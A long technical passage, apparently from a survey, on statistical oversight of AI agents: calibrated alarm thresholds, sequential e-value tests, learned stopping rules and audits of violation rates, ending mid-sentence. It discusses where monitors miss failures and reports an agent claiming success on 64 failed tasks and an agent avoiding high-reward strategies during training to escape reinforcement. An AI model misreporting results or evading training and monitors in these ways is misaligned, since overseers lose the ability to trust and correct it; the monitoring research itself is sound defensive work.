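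The last part of the argument matters because errors can cluster. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error has the worst possible effect, as if the agent had chosen its errors to work together. If an agent takes 10,000 actions between resets with an error rate of 0.1%, it makes ten errors on average, so the data centre must be secure enough to prevent an unacceptable outcome even from far more than ten coordinated bad actions. Where a single action can do irreparable harm, retraining comes too late, and the argument would need a guarantee that the agent behaves well in situations it has never encountered. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for giving too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life, which established safety-critical industries treat as central. The debate sketch partly addresses this criticism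 by continuing training during deployment, but it covers only one narrow use.

Several pieces of the argument do not exist yet. The largest gap is what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, evidence that the agent did not avoid high-reward strategies during training to keep training from reinforcing them. They suggest ways to obtain one, such as training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, but they know of no robust method. The argument also needs human judges with small systematic errors, and they leave the evidence for stability blank. They think nobody can currently use the sketch to make a strong argument for alignment.

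## Alarm thresholds set from labelled past runs

A fixed threshold can carry a guarantee if the overseer chooses it from past runs with known outcomes. As in the rank argument for exchangeable runs, each run enters the calculation as a single number, the most alarming score that the verifier gives at any step. If higher scores mean more suspicion, that number is

$$M = \max_{1 \le t \le T} S_t .$$

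An overseer with threshold $c$ raises an alarm somewhere in the run exactly when $M > c$. To limit the chance of an alarm at any step, we therefore need to consider only $M$, a single number per run, however long the run is.

The limit on false alarms applies to the calibration set's mix of run lengths as a whole. Longer runs tend to have higher maximum scores. If half of all acceptable runs are short and never trigger an alarm, an overall false alarm rate of 5% means a rate of 10% among the long ones.

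*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns image generators, compares this rule with a union bound, which gives each of $T$ steps its own threshold and an equal share $\alpha/T$ of the error allowance. The union bound needs far more data because, under the rank argument, a threshold with error rate $a$ requires at least $1/a - 1$ past runs. To keep false alarms at 5% over 50 steps, each step gets 0.1%, which takes 999 acceptable runs, while using the maximum takes 19.

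A single threshold can be too lenient early in a run if the verifier's suspicion normally rises towards the end, because the late steps of acceptable runs push the threshold up. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, acknowledge that their monitor has this limitation. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robots, uses thresholds that vary over the run. Some of its variants take a separate quantile at each moment, which limits false alarms only at that moment, while others fit one band around the whole curve of scores. *ReAP* also raises an alarm when either of two separately calibrated monitors crosses its threshold, so by the union bound, two monitors that each limit false alarms to 5% could together reach 10%. Another option is to subtract the typical score for each step, estimated from a separate set of runs, and then take the maximum as before.

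### Three rules for choosing the threshold

*Conformal risk control* starts from a count. Let $k(c)$ be the number of past acceptable runs, out of $n$, whose maximum exceeds $c$. The rule takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{k(c)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

With 99 acceptable runs and a 5% target, at most four of them may trigger an alarm, because $(4+1)/100 = 5\%$.

The extra 1 stands for the new run. Suppose the overseer already knew the new run's maximum and picked the lowest threshold that at most 5 of the 100 runs, including the new one, exceed. If the runs are exchangeable, the new run exceeds that threshold with probability at most 5%. The real overseer doesn't know the new run's maximum, so the rule counts the new run as an alarm in advance. This makes the threshold at least as high as the one chosen with full knowledge. Raising a threshold can only remove alarms, so the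 probability of an alarm on the new run is still at most 5%.

That last step needs a *monotone* loss, meaning one that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. False alarms qualify, but total damage may not, because stopping a coding agent halfway through a database migration can do more harm than letting it finish. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, proves that for some non-monotone losses the rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum possible. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that if the overseer chooses from a finite list of $m$ thresholds, the expected loss still exceeds the target by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. With 100 candidate thresholds and 10,000 runs, that is about two percentage points, ignoring the constant factor. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026)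 explains that monotone losses work because they keep the chosen threshold stable when one run is added or removed, and this stability yields the guarantee.

Conformal risk control limits the false alarm rate averaged over calibration sets, so the rate from any one set can be noticeably higher. If the 99 runs are independent and have no tied scores, 44% of calibration sets produce a false alarm rate above 5%, and 9% produce one above 8%.

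An *upper confidence bound* protects the operator of one particular calibration set. The overseer computes, for each threshold, a value that the true false alarm rate exceeds with probability at most $\delta$, and takes the lowest threshold for which this value is within the target. The simplest version comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average strays from the true one:

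$$U(c) = \frac{k(c)}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 99 runs and $\delta = 5\%$, the square-root term alone is 12.3 percentage points, so no threshold can meet a 5% target under this bound. Schirmer and colleagues use a sharper bound.

For a loss that is either 0 or 1, the exact calculation is simple enough to do directly. Sadhuka and colleagues sort the maxima of the acceptable runs from lowest to highest and use the $j$-th as the threshold. Let $q$ be the ideal threshold, the one that a share $\alpha$ of acceptable runs exceed. The $j$-th maximum falls below $q$ only if at least $j$ of the $n$ maxima do, and each does so with probability at most $1-\alpha$. Therefore

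$$\Pr(\text{threshold below } q) \le \Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(n, 1-\alpha) \ge j\big),$$

and the rule picks the smallest $j$ for which the right-hand side is at most $\delta$. With 99 runs and both error levels at 5%, $j$ is 98, so only one past run may trigger an alarm. If $n$ is too small, even the highest maximum is not safe enough. It suffices only when $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)} .$$

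At 95% confidence, the algorithm needs at least 59 acceptable runs for a 5% error rate and 299 for a 1% error rate. With fewer, it sets the threshold at infinity, and the guarantee holds because the overseer never raises an alarm.

| Rule | What the limit covers | Alarms allowed among 99 acceptable runs (5% target) | Fewest runs for a 5% target | Fewest runs for a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
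| Conformal risk control | The average over calibration sets | 4 | 19 | 99 |
| Simple Hoeffding bound | 95% of calibration sets | No threshold qualifies | 600 | 14,979 |
| Binomial order statistic | 95% of calibration sets | 1 | 59 | 299 |

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, used an exact binomial test to set an alarm threshold for an agent that operates a desktop computer. Their monitor kept a running total of warning signs, such as repeated changes of plan and unexpected screens. They tested candidate thresholds in a fixed order, from the highest down, and stopped at the first that failed, to avoid choosing one that looked good by luck. They needed only successful runs to calibrate the monitor. The agent attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and failed 71, claiming success in 64 of those failures. With a 10% allowance for false alarms, the monitor caught 42% of the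 failures, half of these at least 31 steps before the end. With a 20% allowance it caught 56%, compared with 38% for an alarm based only on how much text the agent had produced.

A better verifier catches more failures at the same limit on false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues used two signals to monitor a small model's solutions to mathematics problems. With the false alarm limit set at about 30%, a process reward model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the generating model's own word probabilities caught about half.

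### Limiting missed detections

The same counting works for missed detections if past failures are labelled. A failed run escapes detection when its maximum never exceeds the threshold, so the overseer chooses the highest threshold that misses few enough failed runs. Under conformal risk control, a threshold $c$ that misses $m(c)$ of $n_0$ failed runs is acceptable if $(m(c)+1)/(n_0+1) \le \alpha$. Schirmer and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, no earlier monitoring tool for language models guaranteed a limit on the missed-detection rate, including the sequential tests of Sadhuka and colleagues. However, Sadhuka and colleagues had already suggested swapping the two classes of runs. The swap is valid for the binomial rule because its proof does not depend on what the labels mean.

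The difficulty is collecting enough failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time needs about 5,900 runs to produce 59 failures. Even the 71 failures that Kumar and colleagues collected would give a poor bound, because for a 5% missed detection rate with 95% confidence, the binomial rule allows no misses among 71 (it allows one from 93 upwards). The threshold would have to be just below the score of the lowest-scoring failure, and every acceptable run that scored as high as that failure would set off an alarm. Kumar and colleagues report that their monitor is weak on quick, quiet failures, and a single one of these would determine the threshold. In the mathematics experiments of Schirmer and colleagues, low missed detection rates also came with high false alarm rates.

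An overseer can limit both false alarms and missed detections, but the two limits may conflict. The first sets the lowest permissible threshold and the second sets the highest. If the lowest is above the highest, no threshold meets both limits, and only a more informative verifier helps. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a predictor that relied on the camera put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. When the predictor also used a touch sensor, it made this error only once. If full and empty bottles produced the same distribution of scores, a threshold that caught 90% of the spills would also flag 90% of the harmless movements with an empty bottle.

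### Prediction sets at each step

Conformal prediction in its original form produces a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a robot planner called KnowNo on this idea. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. A language model proposes four next steps, the planner adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns each of the five options a probability. The planner keeps every option above a cutoff. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

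A robot's actions affect which situations it meets next, so the steps are not independent draws. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct option at any step. If the correct options received 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the sequence scores 0.6. With 99 past sequences and a 10% target, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest score, and a new sequence has the correct option in every one of its sets with probability at least 90%. Each situation in the calibration sequences follows from correct actions up to that point. The same is true of the deployed robot until its first mistake, which is enough for the guarantee to hold.

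Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. They also put no cap on the number of questions, so a robot with a poor language model can meet its target by asking at almost every step. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the baselines.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* separates how often an agent errs from how often it asks for help over a chain of decisions, where each step produces a set of possible labels. *Trajectory miscoverage* is the probability that at least one step's set omits the true label. The *escalation rate* is the probability that at least one step's set does not contain exactly one label, in which case the agent hands over to a person. The theorems limit miscoverage, which nobody can observe without the true labels. An operator sees only escalations, which can happen even when the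 set includes the right label, for example as one of three. The agent can also miss the true label without escalating if the set contains a single wrong label.

The paper's agent first sorts network traffic into five categories and then identifies the attack among four variants. It was tested with six open language models on two datasets, which had 500 and 150 calibration cases and 3,500 and 1,376 test cases. For a target of 90%, both prediction sets contained the correct label in 92.7% of cases on average. The lowest of the twelve model and dataset combinations reached 89.4%, which is compatible with a guarantee that averages over calibration sets. The paper does not report the escalation rate, but it was probably close to the miscoverage rate, because more than 99.9% of the prediction sets held one label or none.

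An operator who controls every stage can calibrate on the largest score across the stages, which is the whole-run maximum again, and the paper recommends this where possible. If the stages come from different vendors, the operator may know only each stage's error rate and how often pairs of stages fail together. For two stages, subtracting the overlap from the sum of the error rates gives the overall error rate, but subtracting every pairwise overlap among three or more can give a figure that is too low. If three stages all fail on the same 5% of cases, the error rates and the pairwise overlaps each add up to 15%, so the calculation gives zero when the true rate is 5%.

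### New tasks, changed agents and interventions

The thresholds do not show when new runs have stopped resembling the calibration runs. In a severe test in the security experiment, the first stage kept the threshold calibrated on one dataset and received traffic from the other. Its sets missed the correct category in every one of 2,000 cases, for all six models and in both directions. Two of the models still ranked the correct category first in 77–78% of cases, but with less confidence than the threshold required. This failure was visible because 96–100% of the sets were empty. An alarm threshold may fail without a visible sign, because the overseer would simply stop raising alarms if new kinds of task lowered the verifier's suspicion scores.

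Recalibrating after every change to the agent, or every shift its behaviour causes, can take a lot of labelling. If the agent were updated weekly, like Khosravi and Huo's hospital assistant, a 1% limit with 95% confidence would require 299 newly labelled acceptable runs each week.

The guarantee holds if the overseer only watches the run and ends it at the first alarm, because until then the run proceeds under the same conditions as the calibration runs. If the run resumes after an alarm, the guarantee does not cover the later steps. Kumar and colleagues used alarms to bring in a stronger planner, which raised the number of fully solved tasks from 290 to 305 of 361, but their guarantee covers only the chance of a first alarm.

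An overseer's decisions can also change the data it uses later. *ConfGuard* (2026) monitors maintenance agents for engines and adds a stretch of sensor readings to its history only if the stretch passed inspection. Thresholds calibrated on one stretch at a time missed their 5% target, but thresholds calibrated on whole trajectories met it on both datasets. The target applies to the average share of a healthy engine's readings that the monitor escalates, which is a weaker guarantee than a 5% limit on the chance of any escalation.

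Stopping runs biases the data for the next calibration, because nobody learns whether a stopped run would have ended well. Suppose an overseer has a false alarm rate of 5%, and its operator recalibrates using only the acceptable runs that finished. The 5% of acceptable runs with the highest scores are missing, so the new threshold is lower. It flags those runs plus 5% of the acceptable runs that would have passed before, which raises the true false alarm rate to 9.75%. Another round raises it to 14.3%. To avoid this, the operator has to let a random sample of runs continue past their alarms, in a setting where a bad run can do no damage.

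## Tests that gather evidence as a run unfolds

A threshold on a run's worst score cannot distinguish one bad score from many. Suppose a verifier's only output is a warning, which it gives at 20% of steps in successful runs and 60% in failed ones, independently of earlier steps. Flagging a run at its first warning would falsely flag 67% of successful five-step runs, and the only other option with a single threshold is to flag nothing. Yet four warnings in five steps are about 40 times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

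Sequential testing adds up such evidence over the course of a run. The overseer starts from the hypothesis that the run will succeed, updates a measure of the evidence against that hypothesis after every step, and raises an alarm once the evidence is strong enough. Sadhuka and colleagues based their method, E-valuator, on this idea. They released it in December 2025 and presented it in July 2026 at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML.

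### The density ratio and its alarm threshold

Let $p_1(s_1,\dots,s_t)$ be the probability (or density) of the scores seen so far in runs that eventually succeed, and $p_0(s_1,\dots,s_t)$ the same for runs that eventually fail. The *density ratio* is

$$R_t = \frac{p_0(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_1(s_1,\dots,s_t)}, \qquad R_0 = 1 .$$

A ratio of 10 means these scores are ten times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. The chance that the run will fail also depends on how common failures are. If 1% of runs fail, a ratio of 10 raises that chance from 1% to about 9%.

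In a successful run the ratio is a *martingale*, which means that its expected next value equals its present value. To see this, average over the possible next scores $s$, weighting each by its probability in a successful run:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid \text{past}] = R_{t-1} \sum_s p_1(s \mid \text{past})\,\frac{p_0(s \mid \text{past})}{p_1(s \mid \text{past})} = R_{t-1} \sum_s p_0(s \mid \text{past}) = R_{t-1}.$$

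The probabilities under $p_1$ cancel, and those under $p_0$ add up to 1. The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, and by Ville's inequality an overseer that raises an alarm when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$ has a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. If some scores occur only in failed runs, they drop out of the sum and the expected value is lower, but the bound still holds. The steps may depend on one another in any way, as long as $p_0$ and $p_1$ describe that dependence.

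The ratio is the standard example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value, if the hypothesis is true, is at most 1 no matter when the overseer stops.

### Five steps worked by hand

With the warning rates above, a warning multiplies the ratio by $0.6/0.2 = 3$ and a quiet step multiplies it by $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. For a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is 20.

| Step | Score | Factor | Ratio so far |
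|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Warning | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | Quiet | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | Warning | 3 | 13.5 |
| 5 | Warning | 3 | 40.5 |

The overseer raises an alarm at step 5. If the run had begun with three warnings, the alarm would have come at step 3, with the ratio at 27. The ratio can reach 20 within five steps in only two ways: three warnings at the start, or four warnings with the one quiet step among the first three. The probability that one of these happens in a successful run is $0.2^3 + 3 \times 0.2^4 \times 0.8 = 1.2\%$. In a failed run, it is 37%. The false alarm rate is well below 5% because the run is short and the ratio overshoots 20.

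The factor for each step has to account for the steps before it. Suppose agents in successful runs often retry a failed tool call, so a warning follows another warning with probability 50%, while the chance of a warning at other steps is still 20%. Failed runs still produce warnings at 60% of steps. A warning right after another warning is now weak evidence of failure, with a factor of only $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$, and a quiet step after a warning has a factor of $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. The scores in the table then bring the ratio to 10.4, which is too low to raise an alarm. An overseer who kept using the old factors of 3 and 0.5 would raise a false alarm on 8% of successful runs within five steps, already more than the 5% guarantee allows.

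### What "fastest growth" means

In failed runs, the logarithm of the ratio in the original example rises on average by

$$0.6 \ln 3 + 0.4 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.38$$

per step. The ratio therefore grows by about 47% in a typical step and passes 20 after about eight. This average rise is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, here the scores of failed runs from those of successful runs. The density ratio is *log-optimal*, which means that no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm in failed runs, at whatever point the overseer stops.

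We use the logarithm because evidence multiplies across steps. A more aggressive overseer could make a warning worth 4.5 and a quiet step worth 0.125, which is still a fair bet in successful runs because $0.2 \times 4.5 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 1$. In failed runs, this bet multiplies the expected wealth by 2.75 per step, compared with 2 for the density ratio. But each quiet step cancels more than the gain from one warning, and the logarithm rises by an average of only 0.07 per step, so wealth takes about 42 steps to reach 20. Factors of 5 and 0 would triple the expected wealth at every step of a failed run, but a single quiet step would reduce the gambler's actual wealth to zero for the rest of the run.

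An overseer who is wrong about what failed runs look like gathers evidence more slowly and may lose it. In one simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), a test of whether a coin is fair bets that heads come up 80% of the time, but the true rate is 55%. The logarithm of the evidence then falls by about 0.15 per toss, so the evidence points towards a fair coin even though the coin is biased.

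That mistake doesn't produce false alarms, because the proof needs only $p_1$ to be right. Any distribution fixed in advance can replace $p_0$, since its probabilities also add up to 1. An overseer unsure how failed runs behave can also average the ratios for several guesses. The average of two ratios is at least half the larger one, so averaging delays the alarm in the warning example by about two steps.

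*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this kind of averaging to test whether each of $n$ players follows an agreed policy. The test divides each action's probability under a suspected deviation by its probability under the policy. The policy is known, so the denominator is exact and the guarantee holds without a calibration set. A threshold of $n/\alpha$ keeps the chance of any false accusation across the whole group below $\alpha$. For ten players and a 5% limit, the threshold is 200. The test can show that an agent has departed from the policy, but it cannot show that a run is about to fail if the agent is still following the policy.

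### Learning the ratio from past runs

For a verifier's scores, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are unknown, and an estimated ratio may grow even in successful runs. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a ratio fitted to past data and used directly in the test can have an expected value above 1 even if the hypothesis is true. This can make false rejections much more common. In another simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing*, the coin was fair and the test stopped as soon as the evidence reached 20, or after 500 tosses. Over 10,000 repetitions, the test falsely rejected the hypothesis 4.2% of the time with the proper ratio and 22.5% of the time with a ratio based on maximum likelihood, which keeps choosing the alternative that best fits the tosses already seen.

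E-valuator estimates the ratio with classifiers. For each step $t$, it trains a model $\hat g_t$ to predict from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. If $\hat\pi$ is the share of past runs that succeeded, Bayes' rule gives

$$\hat R_t = \frac{1-\hat g_t(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{\hat g_t(s_1,\dots,s_t)} \cdot \frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi} .$$

For example, if 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 10% chance of success, the ratio is $9 \times 1.5 = 13.5$. Each classifier learns only from runs that lasted at least $t$ steps, while $\hat\pi$ comes from all runs. If failed runs tend to be longer, the fact that a run is still going therefore counts as evidence against it. The classifiers for different steps are trained separately, so their estimates need not together form a fair game.

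Sadhuka and colleagues restore a guarantee by calibrating the alarm threshold. They randomly split the labelled runs into two halves, train the classifiers on one half by simple logistic regression, and set the threshold on the other by applying the binomial rule to each successful run's highest $\hat R_t$. The limit on false alarms then holds however bad the classifiers are, and bad classifiers only make the test miss more failures. But the guarantee covers only most calibration sets and new runs that resemble the past ones, whereas the exact ratio needs no calibration set.

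The calibrated threshold can be lower than $1/\alpha$ as well as higher. In the five-step example, an overseer who knew that no run would exceed five steps could raise the alarm at 13.5. The false alarm rate would be 2.7%, still within the 5% limit, and the test would catch 48% of failures instead of 37%.

Low limits require a lot of data. E-valuator's experiments reserve a tenth of the error allowance for the chance of an unlucky calibration set. With that split, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs in the half of the data used to set the threshold, and a 1% limit requires at least 765. Data is also scarce for later steps, because few past runs reach them. After the last step at which the training half still contains both successes and failures, E-valuator reuses that step's classifier.

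### E-valuator's experiments

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. The tool-calling agent Aviary worked on school mathematics problems (GSM8k) and questions from HotpotQA, while OctoTools, another tool-calling agent, answered medical exam questions (MedQA). Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning step by step, worked on competition mathematics (MATH and AIME) and the multi-subject exam MMLU-Pro. Neither the language-model judge nor the process reward model was a strong verifier. The chance that a successful run scored higher than a failed one, averaged over steps, ranged from 59% on MMLU-Pro to 70% on MedQA, where 50% would be chance. The main experiments used 20% of the runs for calibration and 80% for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

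E-valuator was tested against four other rules. The first flagged a run when the verifier's raw score fell below $\alpha$, and the second did the same with scores recalibrated to match observed success rates. The third also used the raw score, but set its threshold by the same binomial rule as E-valuator. The fourth used the estimated ratio with the uncalibrated threshold $1/\alpha$, which it lowered by a random factor at the final step. Lowering the threshold this way is valid if the ratio is exact.

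E-valuator kept false alarms within the target on every dataset at every target level. The rule with the uncalibrated threshold did so on MedQA and GSM8k but exceeded the target on the other four datasets, most likely because of errors in the estimated ratio. On HotpotQA, with a target of 40%, the results were as follows.

| Rule | False alarm rate | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
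| Estimated ratio, uncalibrated threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The two calibrated rules had the same guarantee, but one caught more than twice as many failures as the other. Part of the gap arose because the threshold on raw scores raised far fewer false alarms than the guarantee allowed. One possible reason is that a judge asked for a probability tends to give round numbers. Many runs then have the same score, and moving the threshold past that score changes the false alarm rate sharply.

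E-valuator also stopped failed runs earlier than the calibrated threshold on raw scores on every dataset except AIME. On MATH, with a 30% target, it stopped them after 5.5 steps on average, while every competing rule took at least 6.8. Many of its alarms on MATH came after the first action, which suggests that the test was partly detecting hard problems, not just runs that had gone wrong. On MMLU-Pro, more of its alarms came later.

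The savings in computation were modest. On MATH, the agent with E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and solved 49% of the problems, compared with 57% when no run was stopped, so it kept 86% of its accuracy. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have saved about as many tokens and kept 84% of the accuracy. In Sadhuka and colleagues' best case, the agent kept 90% of its accuracy with 80% of its tokens, which is clearly better than skipping at random. On MATH, the rules based on raw scores needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach accuracy similar to E-valuator's.

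Results were stable with a few hundred labelled runs, but with 100 on MATH, both error rates varied more between splits. Replacing logistic regression with another standard classifier made little difference. However, the runs were short and the limits were generous. A 40% target allows the overseer to stop two out of every five runs that would have succeeded.

### When one threshold is enough

Schirmer and colleagues found a smaller advantage for accumulated evidence. They compared a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score with two versions of E-valuator, one using the calibrated threshold and one using $1/\alpha$. All the monitors used the same scores and calibration data. On MATH, they monitored Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. They also monitored two collections of harmful text. The Anthropic Red Teaming data consist of conversations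 in which people tried to make a model misbehave, and FineHarm consists of single exchanges.

The version with the uncalibrated threshold exceeded its false-alarm bound for Mistral-7B at the 5% and 10% targets. It caught the most failures at low targets, but only by raising more false alarms than the bound allowed. Operators are most likely to want low targets, but at those targets the test depends on estimated ratios of 10 or 20, and a small set of successful runs contains few examples of such ratios. All the other monitors met their guarantees in the mathematics experiments.

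With the threshold calibrated, E-valuator caught about as many wrong solutions as a single threshold with the same kind of guarantee. It caught more harmful outputs than the other methods on the red-teaming conversations, while the single threshold caught the most on FineHarm. Results differed more between datasets than between methods. Monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for exactly this task, but less than 80% on the conversations, where the verifier was a general-purpose safety classifier.

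The single threshold also raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the wrong solutions it caught on MATH, while both versions of E-valuator took much longer. Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite, but the two groups measured different things. Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches some difficult cases late in the run looks slower. The two groups also used different verifiers. If one low score from a good verifier is nearly conclusive, waiting for more evidence wastes time, but if the scores are coarse or noisy, as in the five-step example, a single score can never be enough. An operator with labelled runs can calibrate both kinds of monitor and compare them on a separate test set. If the results are close, the single threshold has the advantage of needing no classifiers or long runs to train them on.

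### Stopping rules that people can read

A density ratio built from dozens of classifiers gives an operator little idea why a run was stopped. Chen and colleagues instead learn rules from events in the run. Each rule is a set of conditions that must all hold, such as a repeated action and a failed tool call, and the monitor fires at a step if any rule is satisfied. A single firing is weak evidence, so their method, LeBet, accumulates evidence by betting.

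Let $X_s$ be 1 if the monitor fires at step $s$ and 0 otherwise. The evidence after $t$ steps is

$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1-p+p\,e^{\lambda}},$$

where $p$ is a reference firing rate and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the monitor fires with probability $p$, the expected factor is exactly 1. If it fires more often, the evidence tends to grow, and LeBet stops the run when $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$.

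The learning algorithm looks for rules that fire at very different rates in successful and failed runs. At each step, it tracks the share of steps so far on which the rules have fired. It takes the highest value this share reaches in each successful run and the lowest it reaches in each failed run. It then excludes a chosen fraction of runs from each class, those that most narrow the gap between the two classes, and maximises the gap between the rest. There are too many combinations of conditions to try them all, so the algorithm makes small random edits to the rules and keeps the best set it finds.

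Chen and colleagues tried this on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite, with a coding agent built on the small model Ministral 3 8B. They used 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation. A language model helped propose conditions, which they expanded into a pool of 5,356. The chosen monitor had seven rules. The algorithm set aside a tenth of the successful training runs and 60% of the failed ones. The running share of steps on which the monitor fired then stayed at or below 68% in the remaining successful runs and at or above 88% in the remaining failed ones. The reference rate was the midpoint, 78%.

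With the bet they used, each firing of the monitor multiplies the evidence by about 1.066, and each step without a firing multiplies it by about 0.768. At $\alpha = 1\%$ the evidence has to reach 100, which takes at least 73 steps. If the monitor fires at 88% of steps, it takes about 190. A test this slow suits agents that run for hundreds of steps but would be useless for the short runs in E-valuator's experiments.

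Of the 120 evaluation runs, 98 would have failed without intervention and 22 would have succeeded. LeBet stopped 29 of the failures and 3 of the successes, which saved 34.46% of the tokens. Of the 88 runs it allowed to finish, 19 (21.59%) succeeded, compared with 22 of 120 (18.33%) without a monitor. Chen and colleagues call this percentage output precision.

The false alarm rate was therefore 13.64%, although $\alpha$ was 1%. This is consistent with the theorem, because $\alpha$ limits only the false alarms that come from bad luck in the betting. The full limit also includes the tenth of successful runs that the learning algorithm was allowed to set aside, plus terms for the risk that rules learned from one sample work less well on the next run. With 34 successful training runs and 90% confidence, those parts total about 34% under a simplified formula in the paper, even in ideal conditions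 and before adding the betting term. The evaluation also had only 22 successful runs, so its result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

Besides exchangeability within each class of runs, LeBet's guarantee requires the learning procedure to be *stable*, because it uses the same runs both to learn the rules and to set the betting parameters. Roughly, this means that with high probability, learning from a different sample from the same pool would change the extremes of the monitor's average firing probability only slightly for most runs. The rules may change as long as this holds. The theorem has a machine-checked proof, but that does not show that a particular search is stable, and a search over 5,356 conditions with so few successful runs could easily fit chance patterns in the sample. False alarms rose from 1 in 34 successful training runs to 3 in 22 evaluation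 runs, though these numbers are too small to show whether this happened.

### A limit on false alarms does not limit missed failures

LeBet missed 69 of the 98 failures. On HotpotQA, the calibrated threshold on raw scores missed 64% of failures while staying well within its limit on false alarms. That limit concerns only successful runs, so an overseer that never flagged a failure would also meet it.

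A test catches more failures when scores differ more between failed and successful runs, and when runs last longer. Suppose warnings came at 30% of steps in failed runs instead of 60%, and still at 20% in successful ones. In a failed run, the logarithm of the density ratio would then rise by an average of only 0.028 per step, and the ratio would typically take over 100 steps to reach 20. The test would usually miss failures in runs of 50 steps, even though it would be log-optimal and its 5% guarantee would be exact.

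Chen and colleagues prove a limit on missed failures, under the same assumptions and provided the monitor fires often enough in failed runs. But that limit includes the share of failures the algorithm was allowed to set aside, so with that share at 60%, the theorem could not guarantee stopping more than 40% of failures, even with unlimited data.

To limit missed failures, Sadhuka and colleagues suggest that the overseer instead assume the run will fail and look for evidence that it will succeed, using the inverse ratio $1/R_t$. In the warning example, a quiet step now multiplies the evidence by 2 and a warning divides it by 3. Five quiet steps in a row bring the evidence to 32, above the threshold of 20, so the overseer clears the run. This happens within five steps in 33% of successful runs and 1% of failed ones. The limit on missed failures applies only if the overseer stops or escalates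 every run it has not cleared, which here includes two thirds of the successful ones.

An overseer can also use both tests together, as in the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. This test raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 20, clears the run if the ratio falls to 1/20, and otherwise continues monitoring. After five steps of the example, it has flagged 1.2% of successful runs and cleared 1% of failed ones. It has reached no decision on 66% of successful runs and 62% of failed ones. If the agent finishes one of these undecided runs at that point, someone still has to decide what to do with its work.

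## Auditing a deployed agent across many runs

An alarm during a run concerns only that run. If an agent takes thousands of actions a day, its operator also needs to know how often the agent commits violations overall, including those no monitor caught. One way to find out is an audit, in which a reviewer examines some of the agent's past actions and labels each as a violation or not.

Suppose the operator permits violations on 1% of actions. An auditor can play the gambler's game again, starting with a wealth of 1 and betting that the true rate is higher. After $n$ audited actions, the wealth is

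$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_i (L_i - r)\big),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th audited action, $r$ is the permitted rate, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. The auditor chooses $\lambda_i$ between 0 and $1/r$ before seeing $L_i$, and may use all earlier results to do so. If every action has at most a probability $r$ of being a violation, given everything that came before, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so by Ville's inequality an alarm threshold of $1/\alpha$ again limits the false alarm probability to $\alpha$.

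Whereas the tests on single runs required someone to estimate the odds from past data, here the operator sets them, because the permitted rate is the hypothesis under test. The auditor therefore needs no calibration set, and the agent and its tasks may change during the audit. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proves this guarantee for any loss between 0 and 1. An alarm means that the rate probably exceeded the limit at some point, so one bad week can justify an alarm even if the average for the year is below the limit.

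### How long detection takes

Suppose the agent's true rate is 3%. The bet with the fastest growth is $\lambda \approx 2.02$, which multiplies wealth by 3 after a violation and by 0.98 after a clean action. The logarithm of wealth then rises on average by

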